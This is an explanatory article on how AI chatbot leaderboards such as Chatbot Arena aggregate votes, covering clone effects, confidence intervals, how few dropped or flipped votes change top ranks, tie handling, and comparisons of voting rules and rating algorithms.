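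The flat MMLU results are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a model could become much better at answering open-ended requests without improving its MMLU score. A better test would use open-ended prompts from another source, with human judges. The experiment also had only one training run for each mix, and Cohere's standard data may have been unusually poor preparation for ArenaHard.

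The rise of Arena's own image model on the text-to-image ranking suggests that training on Arena's votes can also raise a model's rank when the voters are human. That gain may well come partly from better images, since Arena's users are people whose preferences count. A text model could also gain rank by training on prompts that recur on the site, which is a less useful kind of improvement.

### How clones change other models' scores

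Entering many similar models can also change their competitors' scores. A clone is an entrant that performs the same, or nearly the same, as another entrant against every opponent. Adding clones changes the gaps between scores when models beat each other in a cycle, but not, apart from noise, when a single strength per model fits the votes.

Take the 60% cycle, where A, B and C score the same with one entry each. Now A's developer enters two extra copies of A, and every pair has equal weight:

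- Each copy of A ties with the other two copies, wins 60% against B and wins 40% against C, for an average of 50%.
- B wins 40% against each of the three copies and 60% against C, for an average of 45%.
- C wins 60% against each of the three copies and 40% against B, for an average of 55%.

The fit puts C about 28 points above the copies of A and B about 28 points below them, so it predicts that C beats B in 58% of their battles. In fact, B wins 60% of them. Making a single A three times as likely to appear had the same effect, but reweighting the pairs can undo that. Here the pairs already have equal weight, but more of them include A.

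A's developer gains a lead over B this way but falls behind C, so cloning is risky for a developer who doesn't know which models beat which. A company can also distort the ranking by accident when it releases several versions of one model. An operator can undo the distortion by treating the copies as one entrant. If each copy's battles with B and C get a third of the usual weight, all three models tie again. Some voting rules are designed to ignore exact clones, but with real models, someone still has to decide how similar two versions must be to count as clones.

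The effect should be small on a large leaderboard. Suppose 27 clones join a leaderboard of 427 models, and a competitor wins five percentage points more often against them than its score predicts. The clones make up about 6% of its opponents, so its average win rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points. This raises its score by roughly two points if its battles are mostly even, and somewhat more if many are one-sided. A few clones would matter much more on a ranking of only the top 20 models.

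Entering several similar models also pushes competitors down the table without changing any scores. On 22 November 2026, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 held three of the top four places on Arena's text table. Meta's Muse Wonder was level with the weakest of the three, and would have ranked second if Google had entered only its best version. Readers can compare companies by counting only each company's best model.

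### Arena's entry rules now

Soon after the study appeared, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release. Under its current, broader policy, Arena marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", but does not specify how many.

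The rules are stricter for a company that wants its score on the leaderboard at launch, before general release. The company must:

- promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score
- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release
- keep the model available for at least 30 days.

Arena removes the model if the released version differs. These rules would probably have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, or forced Meta to release it. They don't stop a company from tuning a model for Arena's voters and then selling it to the public, though users could at least try it themselves.

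Developers may still test several private variants if Arena has the capacity. Arena gives them the results privately, along with conversation data. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but no one can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tested or how they scored. It also leaves unclear whether votes cast before a release still count toward the final score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time per company. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, made the milder request that Arena list the number of variants tested and their scores beside each leading model. He also criticised Arena's first response, which stressed that it publishes only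 the released model's score. Publishing only that score lets a company choose which score the public sees.

A limit of three variants would reduce the benefit of luck from 2.0 standard errors to about 0.85, but it would also prevent companies from using Arena to find their best model. Publishing the scores seems better because it lets readers correct for luck themselves. Suppose a company's 27 variants average 1,480 points with a standard deviation of 21, and the best scores 1,522. If each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, noise accounts for about 9% of the variance. The best estimate of the winner's true score is therefore 9% closer to the average, or about 1,518. If the standard deviation were only 6.3 points, noise could explain all the differences, and the best estimate of the winner's true score would be the average.

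## Measuring how few votes decide the top places

Arena prints a margin of error beside each score. A score of 1,526 ± 10, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 1,516 to 1,536. If Arena could collect its votes again many times and compute an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. One way to compute an interval is the bootstrap. The analyst draws votes at random from the record, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then refits the scores to that sample. The analyst repeats both steps hundreds of times, and the middle 95% of a model's refitted scores gives its interval.

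An interval's width depends mainly on the number of votes. On one of Arena's smaller tables, the leader had a margin of ±25 from 605 votes and the runner-up ±12 from 2,927, so about five times as many votes halved the margin. The intervals cover only chance variation in the votes, not the effect of a company picking its best variant, and adaptive pairing can make them too narrow.

### From intervals to a range of ranks

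The intervals also determine each model's rank spread, whose two ends Arena defines as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The first four models on one of Arena's tables show how this works:

| Model's developer | Score | Interval | Spread among these four | Spread on the full table |
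|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1–4 | 1–8 |
| Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3–4 | 3–10 |

Both Google models' intervals start above 1,513, so the Anthropic model can be third at best. Its worst rank on the full table is tenth because the intervals of models further down also reach above 1,501. The second and third models' intervals appear to meet exactly at 1,517, but the published spreads imply that they overlap slightly before rounding.

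Arena tells readers to treat two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is misleading. The rank spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, but the score intervals behind those spreads don't overlap, which puts the first model ahead.

Overlapping score intervals don't prove that two models are tied. The second model leads the third by 11 points. If their errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, so a direct comparison would favour the second model. The rank spread separates them only if the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, 5 + 6 = 11 points. That extra caution is reasonable on a table with 427 models, where some pairs will look different by chance.

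Rank spreads are much wider on leaderboards with less data. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each, and the leader's spread ran from 1 to 29. The leader would rank 29th only if its true score were at the bottom of its interval and the scores of 28 other models were all near the top of theirs, which is very unlikely. Still, someone choosing a model for mathematics had little reason to prefer the first-ranked model to the fifth.

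### Finding the votes that decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every combination isn't practical, because their 57,477 early Chatbot Arena votes contain about 1.65 billion possible pairs, and the rankings would have to be recomputed without each pair.

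They instead use a first-order approximation, which assumes that scores change in a straight line as a vote's weight falls from one to zero. If the other models' scores stay fixed, dropping one vote changes a model's score by about

174 × (p − y) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's battles)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of winning, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Suppose a model has 2,000 battles and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, so the sum is 400. Dropping a loss in a battle the model had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by 174 × 0.9/400, or about 0.4 points. Dropping a win in such a battle lowers its score by only about 0.04 points, so upsets have the most influence.

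The full method allows all the scores to move together:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much dropping each vote would change the gap between two models, starting with the closest pair.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer. Every reported reversal is real because step 4 is an exact refit. The search can still miss a smaller set of votes that would cause the same reversal, because votes with little effect individually may have a larger effect together. The counts are therefore upper limits on the number of votes needed.

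| Dataset | Votes or matches dropped | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
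| MT-bench, human voters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. Removing those two votes moves it above GPT-4-1106-preview. When Huang and colleagues had a newer AI model compare the answers, it picked GPT-4's both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, suggested in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

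That may be true, but the search favours upsets, so it would find odd-looking votes even if every voter had been careful. Deleting those votes also doesn't correct the ranking, because the other GPT-4 version presumably had some unlucky losses too, and those stay in the record.

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert voters, mostly graduate students. The voters can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly robust with an AI judge. It also has only six models, so close rivals are less likely. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the total includes votes between models that aren't contending for first place, and these make up a larger share on a leaderboard with 64 models than on one with six.

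### Why close leaders look fragile

If two models are nearly tied, a few votes should be enough to reverse them. In a contest between two models, the winner's margin is the number of its votes that must be dropped to produce a tie. With n votes, a lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, tested against the assumption that the models are evenly matched, when the margin reaches about 1.96 × √n. That is 196 votes out of 10,000, or 2%, but only 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. There can be good evidence that one model is better even when dropping a small percentage of votes would erase its lead.

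The two-vote result differs because the GPT-4 versions were so close that their order was essentially undecided. When Huang and colleagues removed GPT-4-1106-preview from the data, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. When they removed all the models they had ranked second to fifth, it took 63. At 0.4 points per vote, as in the example above, 63 votes would offset a lead of about 25 points.

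Random deletions had much less effect. Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random and repeated this 100 times. In the Chatbot Arena data, where 1% is about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of the trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader never changed.

They reply that rankings based on confidence intervals are fragile too. Chatbot Arena used to publish only the best rank in each model's range, so several models could share first place. Dropping 29 votes changed which models shared it. However, any cutoff has borderline cases. If a model's interval falls just short of the leader's, a tiny change can bring it into the tie for first, even though the evidence about both models has barely changed.

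Large leads are much harder to erase. A 200-point lead implies a 76% win rate, so erasing it would mean dropping 52 of every 100 votes between the two models, all of them wins for the stronger one. Erasing a seven-point lead, like the one at the top of Arena's text table in November 2026, would mean dropping only two of every 100. The real calculation also uses battles against other opponents, but the contrast is the same. A buyer can rely on a 200-point lead, but a seven-point lead is too small to settle which model ranks higher.

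### Flipping votes, adding votes and removing models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the method to other changes in the data. Besides dropping votes, they add new ones, flip existing ones so that the loser wins, and remove whole models. They measure how these changes affect the overall order, the confidence intervals and which models hold the top places.

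Flipping a vote moved ranks more than dropping or adding one, because a flip takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes. Changing the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data took three flips, five drops or nine additions. On MT-bench, it took 46 flips or 92 drops, and no tested set of additions was enough within a limit of 5% of the votes.

The nine additions are the most worrying result for ordinary use because they changed the leader even when the higher-scored model won every added battle, so a day of honest voting could easily have done the same.

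Their search had to drop five votes to change the ranking, while Huang and colleagues had needed to drop only two. On WebDev Arena, the counts were 179 and 18, respectively. The gap suggests that these searches can miss much smaller sets of votes, so an operator shouldn't take a high count as proof that a ranking is robust.

The overall order was much more stable than first place. Thirty carefully chosen flips reduced Kendall's correlation with the original ranking to about 0.985, meaning roughly 15 of the 2,016 model pairs changed order. Thirty drops reversed about six pairs, and random changes had almost no effect.

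Removing a model had broader effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Models with many battles tended to have the most influence. On MT-bench, removing the most influential model eliminated 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the other models.

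They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval had to end up above its rival's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, they had to drop 19 votes instead of two to reverse the models in 22nd and 23rd place. But they tested only the pair of neighbours that was easiest to reverse in each dataset, so the results are weak evidence about a typical pair.

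Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that platforms calculate robustness scores before they publish rankings. If a score is low, the platform could report the order more cautiously, collect more votes on the affected models or delay the update. They rightly advise against treating influential votes as invalid.

Their combined score is less useful than its parts, however. It averages the results for the leader, the overall order and the confidence intervals. The score is nearly the same for the Chatbot Arena data (0.656) and MT-bench (0.662), even though one leader could fall after three flips and the other only after 46. Collecting more votes also narrows the intervals slowly, by less than 1% for a model given 12 well-chosen extra battles in their tests.

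### Deliberate manipulation

The same sensitivity gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena to estimate that about a thousand votes could raise a chosen model's rank or lower a competitor's. This estimate is a better guide to the risk of manipulation than the two-vote result, because an outsider can't delete other people's votes or choose which models appear.

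Arena already used bot protection, limits on how quickly people can vote, and checks for malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, which they expect to make manipulation much more expensive. These filters are less suited to catching careless voters, who may be hard to distinguish from other users. The researchers cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

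### What a tie is worth

How ties are counted affects the size of the gaps that all these tests measure. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 battles against B, loses 35 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 55% and a rating lead of 35 points. Leaving the ties out gives A 45 wins in 80 battles, or 56.25%, and a rating lead of 44 points.

Arena's own tables show a similar effect. The top four models in the rank-spread example span 19 points, and 24 in Arena's version without ties. The leader's margin of error also grew, from ±10 to ±13, so the wider spread isn't stronger evidence. The top eight places stayed the same, but a different model took ninth.

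A third option is to predict ties separately. The Rao-Kupper model, published in 1967, adds a threshold t to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(lead of A − t)/400))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((lead of A + t)/400))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With t at 70 points, equally rated models tie 20% of the time. Ties fall to about 18% when one model leads by 100 points and to about 15% when it leads by 200.

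In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% of which were ties. A single tie threshold for all models gave errors of more than 10% on ties. Letting the threshold depend on which two models were being compared reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, since one version they highlight uses 2,580 tie parameters to describe 3,455 pairs of models. The leading models' ranks stayed stable across the 12 methods compared in detail, while those of lower-ranked models varied more.

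Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute these methods' assumption that a tie is evidence of similar strength. They ran four rating systems through three sets of Arena battles in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Skipping the updates after ties improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% on average, in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

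An AI model also rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the competing models' ratings made almost no difference to how often they tied, except among the largest tenth of gaps, where ties were slightly less common.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Rao-Kupper model also predicts only a small drop in ties when one model leads by 100 points. The effect of easy prompts matters more for a leaderboard. If easier prompts raised the share of ties in the example from 20% to 40%, and A kept the same ratio of wins to losses, its lead would shrink from 35 points to 26 under the half-win rule.

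## Choosing a rule that gives one order despite cycles

If votes contain a cycle, any single order must contradict at least one majority, and ranking rules differ in which one they contradict. The table below gives each row model's win rate against each column model, with every pair meeting equally often.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 40% | 58% | 1.53 |
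| B | 45% | – | 70% | 80% | 1.95 |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 60% | 1.50 |
| D | 42% | 20% | 40% | – | 1.02 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D loses to all three, so any sensible rule ranks it last, and such rules differ only in how they order A, B and C.

### Adding up the win rates

The simplest rule ranks the models by the totals in the last column, which gives B, A, C, D. A Bradley-Terry fit produces the same order when every pair counts equally. It puts B 76 points above A, A 5 points above C, and C 88 points above D. B comes first despite losing to A, because it beats C and D by wide margins. The fit predicts that A beats C 51% of the time, although C wins 60% of their battles.

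The Borda count is closely related to ranking by total win rate. Each voter ranks the models, and a model earns one point for every model ranked below it. Each point is a pairwise win, so if every voter ranks every model, the Borda count gives the same order as total win rate. Both rules ignore which opponents a model beat, so an extra win over D counts as much as an extra win over B.

### Counting the opponents beaten

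Copeland's rule gives a model one point for each opponent it beats more than half the time, and half a point for each tie. A, B and C each beat two opponents, so they tie on two points, and D has none. The rule needs a separate tie-break to produce a full order here. It also ignores the size of each majority, so B's 80% against D earns the same one point as A's 55% against B.

### Overruling the weakest majority

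Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, starts with the most lopsided result and works down, accepting each result unless it contradicts those already accepted:

1. B goes above D (80%).
2. B goes above C (70%).
3. C goes above A and above D (both 60%).
4. A goes above D (58%).
5. A should go above B (55%), but B is already above C and C above A, so the rule skips this result.

The order is B, C, A, D. Kemeny's rule reaches the same order by a different route. It looks for the order that agrees with the most votes. With 100 votes on each pair, there are 600 votes and 24 possible orders, of which four matter here:

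| Order | Majorities overruled | Votes that agree |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 373 |
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 363 |
| B, A, C, D | A over B, C over A | 353 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 343 |

The Bradley-Terry order is third on this list, because it overrules two majorities where one would do.

When several cycles overlap, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule can disagree. Ranked pairs ranks results only by strength, so it keeps a strong result even if the final order then contradicts several weaker ones. Kemeny's rule drops the strong result if the weaker ones together contain more votes. It also counts a vote for the lower-ranked model the same whether the two models are next to each other or at opposite ends of the order.

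### A model that beats every other

A Condorcet winner is a model that beats each of the others more than half the time. The four-model table has none. When one exists, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule always put it first, but total win rates, Borda and Bradley-Terry may not. In Xing's example, A beats each of its two rivals 60% of the time but finishes second in the Bradley-Terry fit.

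*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller example. Two voters rank three competitors A, B, C, and three voters rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two. But Elo ranks A first, because A beats B by five votes to zero and so wins 70% of its comparisons, while C wins 60%.

Different rules can rank the same agent very differently in real data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared 150 AI agents on 46 tasks in a simulated 3D world, treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by score. With 13 trials per task, one agent beat 148 rivals and tied with the other. Copeland's rule and ranked pairs put it first, but Borda put it seventh. It probably finished very low on a few tasks, and each low finish loses many Borda points but only one vote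 against each rival.

Both answers are reasonable. A buyer who can choose only one model has good reason to want the one that most users prefer in each head-to-head comparison. Average win rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how a model does against the whole field, provided they care about that field.

### Weak newcomers and copies

Suppose a weak model E is added. A beats it 80% of the time, B 85%, C 90% and D 60%. The totals become 2.80 for B, 2.40 for C and 2.33 for A. C overtakes A because it beats E more often, although no vote between A and C has changed. Under Copeland's rule, each of the four older models gains a point, so the tie remains. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule place E last and keep the others in the same order, as they do with any new model that loses to all the others.

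Copies are harder to handle. If A's developer enters a second, identical A, C beats one more opponent and B doesn't. Copeland's rule then puts C first with three points, ahead of both copies of A on 2.5 and B on two. Ranked pairs still gives B, C, A, D, with the copies side by side. Kemeny's rule gives the same order with two copies, but keeping B first now means overruling ten votes for every copy of A, while overruling B's win over C means overruling 40. With five copies of A, the first total reaches 50, so Kemeny's rule overrules B's win over C instead, and C moves to first place.

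### Results close to 50%

With 100 votes on each pair, A's 55% against B has a standard error of five percentage points, so B would be level or ahead about one time in six. B would then beat or tie every other model, and a handful of votes would have broken Copeland's three-way tie. Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule would keep the same order, since they had already ranked B above A despite A's win.

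Both rules are sensitive to a different comparison, between A's 55% win rate over B and C's 60% win rate over A. If chance made A's rate look higher than C's, both rules would overrule C's win instead, and A would move from third place to first. This would happen in roughly a quarter of repeats with 100 votes on each pair, and in about 1% with 1,000.

Ranking by total win rate is steadier at the top. It would put B first more than 99% of the time, even with 100 votes on each pair, because a small change in one win rate changes a total only slightly. Second place is much less reliable because A's total exceeds C's by only 0.03. Establishing that gap at the usual 5% significance level would take about 8,100 votes on each pair.

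### Computing cost and missing pairs

| Rule | Order in the example | Must put a Condorcet winner first | Work for m models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total win rates | B, A, C, D | No | One pass through the table |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | Yes | One pass through the table |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A, D | Yes | About m³ steps |
| Kemeny | B, C, A, D | Yes | Up to m! orders to check |

For Arena's 427 text models, m³ is 78 million, which is trivial for a computer. Kemeny's rule is much harder to compute, because ten models have 3.6 million possible orders and 20 have 2.4 quintillion. Models that lose to everyone above them can be set aside, as D was, so the search only has to cover models linked by cycles. But noisy results among hundreds of similar models could easily link a large group in cycles.

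Missing pairs are a more serious obstacle on a public leaderboard. Copeland's rule gives no point for an opponent a model was never compared with, so a new model would rank low just because it had few comparisons. Under ranked pairs, there may be no chain of results that places one model above another. Bradley-Terry infers the missing results, but this is risky because it assumes each model has a single strength. The voting rules are therefore best suited to a small group of top models that have all been compared with each other.

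### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization, or SCO, tries to approximate Kemeny's order without checking every order. It gives each competitor a rating θ and charges a cost for every vote. A vote for x over y costs

1 / (1 + e^((θ_x − θ_y)/τ))

where τ sets the scale. If x is rated far above y, the vote costs almost nothing, and if x is far below y, it costs almost 1. When the ratings are well separated, the total cost is therefore very close to the number of votes that contradict the order, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises.

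Bradley-Terry also penalizes upsets but, unlike SCO, sets no upper limit on the penalty. On the Arena scale, an upset against a 400-point lead adds a penalty of 2.4 in the Bradley-Terry fit and 0.91 under SCO. For an 800-point lead, the penalties are 4.6 and 0.99. Bradley-Terry will therefore misorder two close models if that helps it fit lopsided results elsewhere, while SCO is much less prone to do so.

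Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating allowed when the total loss is minimised. Raising that model's rating lowers the loss from its comparisons with each opponent, because more votes favour it than oppose it, and leaves all other comparisons unchanged. The total loss therefore keeps falling until the rating reaches the limit. This also means that SCO ratings are useful only for ordering models, since the gap between two ratings doesn't translate into a win rate.

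The ratings that minimize the loss are hard to find because gradient descent, which improves the ratings in small steps, can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves. The researchers tested it on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. For groups with up to 500 competitors, it ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the cases where one existed, but above 500 competitors the figure fell to 56%. On the 865 sets small enough to compute Kemeny's order exactly, the average share of pairs in the wrong order was at most 4.3% for every group size. A slower method that searches for the true minimum had numerical problems with only five competitors.

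In simulated contests among 20 players, SCO also came closer to the true order than the other methods when at least 59% of pairs had never met. This is encouraging for leaderboards, but each simulated player had one true skill level, and the noise was small compared with the differences in skill. The simulation therefore had no true cycles, and its results were more predictable than votes between two good chatbots.

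The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, played by 52,958 people. Each game has 21 pairs of players, and the error is the number of pairs that finished in the opposite order to the ranking. Random guessing would average 10.5 errors per game. Elo and Copeland's rule both averaged 8.34 and SCO averaged 8.10, which means SCO predicted 61.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.3% for the other two. A variant of SCO averaged 8.05, but it isn't guaranteed to rank a Condorcet winner first. Both SCO figures slightly overstate the gains, because each is the lowest point of an error curve measured on the test games, and the error rose again with further training.

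The 2023 paper found that Copeland's rule did significantly better than Elo on the same games, but the 2024 results do not show this advantage. The voting rules' treatment of majorities is therefore a stronger argument for them than better predictions.

### Voting rules on chatbot votes

Lanctot and colleagues also applied voting rules to an early Chatbot Arena release of 33,000 conversations with 20 models. Each of the top five models beat every model ranked below it, so there was no cycle among them. GPT-4 came first, followed by Claude-v1 and Claude-instant-v1. Copeland's rule and ranked pairs agreed on the first 12 places, and the overall order mostly matched Elo's.

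A rule called maximal lotteries revealed a cycle lower in the ranking. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-Snoozy by two, and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two. One reversed vote in either of the close matchups would have made it a tie. Ranked pairs put GPT4All-13B-Snoozy first of the three by dropping its loss to ChatGLM-6B. Dropping its equally narrow win over RWKV-4-Raven-14B instead would have put it last.

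The choice of rule mattered little in the other tests. One test treated 54 Atari games as voters ranking eight game-playing programs. No two games produced the same order, yet all nine rules put the same program first, and their rankings differed only in where they placed one other program. On AgentBench, a set of eight practical tasks for 25 language models, GPT-4 came first under every rule.

A larger comparison seems to give a similar result. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models, each of which attempted every problem from four mathematics contests 80 times. The methods' rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, depending on the contest, which means that about six of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order. Between 19 and 34 methods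 matched the accuracy ranking exactly. A few voting rules and some methods that weight problems by difficulty differed most from it, with correlations as low as 0.68, or about 30 pairs in the opposite order.

But this experiment could not have contained a cycle. One model beats another on a problem if it is right and the other is wrong. Problems that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so a model's wins minus its losses against a rival equal the difference in their numbers of correct answers. The more accurate model therefore wins every matchup. Agreement among the rules on such data doesn't show that they would agree on human votes.

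The study is more informative about noise. With one attempt per problem instead of 80, even the best method on each contest reversed an average of 14 to 21 pairs. An operator with limited data would improve the ranking more by collecting more data than by switching between sensible rules.

### Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain

Most leaderboards choose between rating algorithms rather than voting rules. Daynauth and colleagues compared four rating algorithms on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 battles among 57 models, some with fewer than 1,000 battles and others with more than 30,000. The set from SLAM, an evaluation tool, had 2,858 battles among 11 models, each with 501 to 529 battles.

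Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, the researchers tested Glicko, a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is. When the opponent's rating is uncertain, Glicko predicts the result from a smaller rating lead. If the opponent has the usual starting uncertainty of 350 points, a 200-point lead counts as only 134, and the expected win rate falls from 76% to 68%.

The fourth algorithm is a Markov chain in which walkers move from model to model. At each step, a walker picks one of the current model's past battles at random and goes to the winner with 80% probability, or to the loser otherwise. The algorithm ranks models by how much time the walkers spend on them. In the four-model example, the walkers would spend 32% of their time on B, 25% on A, 24% on C and 18% on D, which is the same order that total win rates give.

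For the first test, the researchers found sets of three models in which one beat a second and the second beat a third, then checked whether each ranking kept that order. For the second, they hid a quarter of the votes and scored how well the predicted numbers of wins matched the actual ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
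|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The methods barely differ on SLAM. The percentages in the second column correspond to 62 to 68 sets out of 120, so the best and worst methods differ by six sets. The rankings were also similar, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two methods. On the uneven Arena data, correlations fell as low as 0.74, so the choice of algorithm mattered much more.

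Bradley-Terry's weaker predictions on Arena in Daynauth and colleagues' paper may come from how the paper handles ties. Its Bradley-Terry formula counts only wins and losses, while its Elo formula counts a tie as half a win, so a model that often ties would seem to win too many battles under Bradley-Terry. Daynauth and colleagues instead blame the uneven pairings, which they say made Bradley-Terry overrate strong models such as GPT-4-turbo. That explanation is doubtful because a plain Bradley-Terry fit matches each model's total wins in the votes used to fit it, however uneven the pairings are, so it shouldn't overstate them by much in a random quarter of the same votes.

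The evidence against Elo is stronger. Daynauth and colleagues shuffled the SLAM votes 10,000 times and combined the resulting ratings. When they repeated the procedure, two models swapped places. They also found that changing Elo's constant K from 3 to 5 altered some ranks. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or evenly paired datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. Glicko suits competitors whose strength changes, but it still processes votes in sequence when the models are fixed. A Bradley-Terry fit with valid confidence intervals also shows which ratings are uncertain because the models have few battles.

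### When the win rates hide a large minority

All the rules so far use only the table of win rates, so they ignore which votes came from the same people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, users fall into ten equal groups with more varied tastes. Each pair of models has the same win rate in the second example as in the first, so any rule based on win rates must give the same answer for both.

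Bradley-Terry ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f. This works well in the second example for users who try only the top three, because every user's favourite is a, b or c. In the first example, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least. A top three of a, b and f would include every user's favourite in the first example but leave out the favourite of 20% of users in the second.

Haghtalab and colleagues call a list of k models locally stable if, for each model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on it. In the first example, the list a, b, c is not locally stable because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is above the 33% limit. The researchers designed a method that builds a single ranking in which the top k models are approximately locally stable for every k. In experiments based on Arena data, its rankings were more stable than Bradley-Terry's.

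The method needs several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to the length of the list, whereas a leaderboard vote normally compares one pair. Its mathematical guarantee is also loose, since for a single list of k models it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k, which is more than 100% for a top ten. The case for using it on short lists therefore depends on experiments that used partly simulated preferences. The idea is still valuable for a platform whose users disagree in consistent ways, because a win-rate table can't reveal a minority with consistent preferences, however it is rearranged.

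### When a new rule would change a leaderboard

When strong stochastic transitivity holds and all pairs count equally, total win rates, Bradley-Terry, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule all give the same order. If only weak transitivity holds, Bradley-Terry may give a different order, but Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule still agree. Those three can disagree only when there is a cycle or an exact tie.

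On a table like Arena's, changing the rule is therefore unlikely to reverse the order of two models 200 points apart. It could well swap neighbours, but the new order would often be less certain than the old. Suppose the true win rate between the top two models is 51%. With 1,000 direct votes between them, most votes would go to the wrong model about a quarter of the time. Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule rely heavily on that one majority, while Bradley-Terry also uses each model's results against all the other models.

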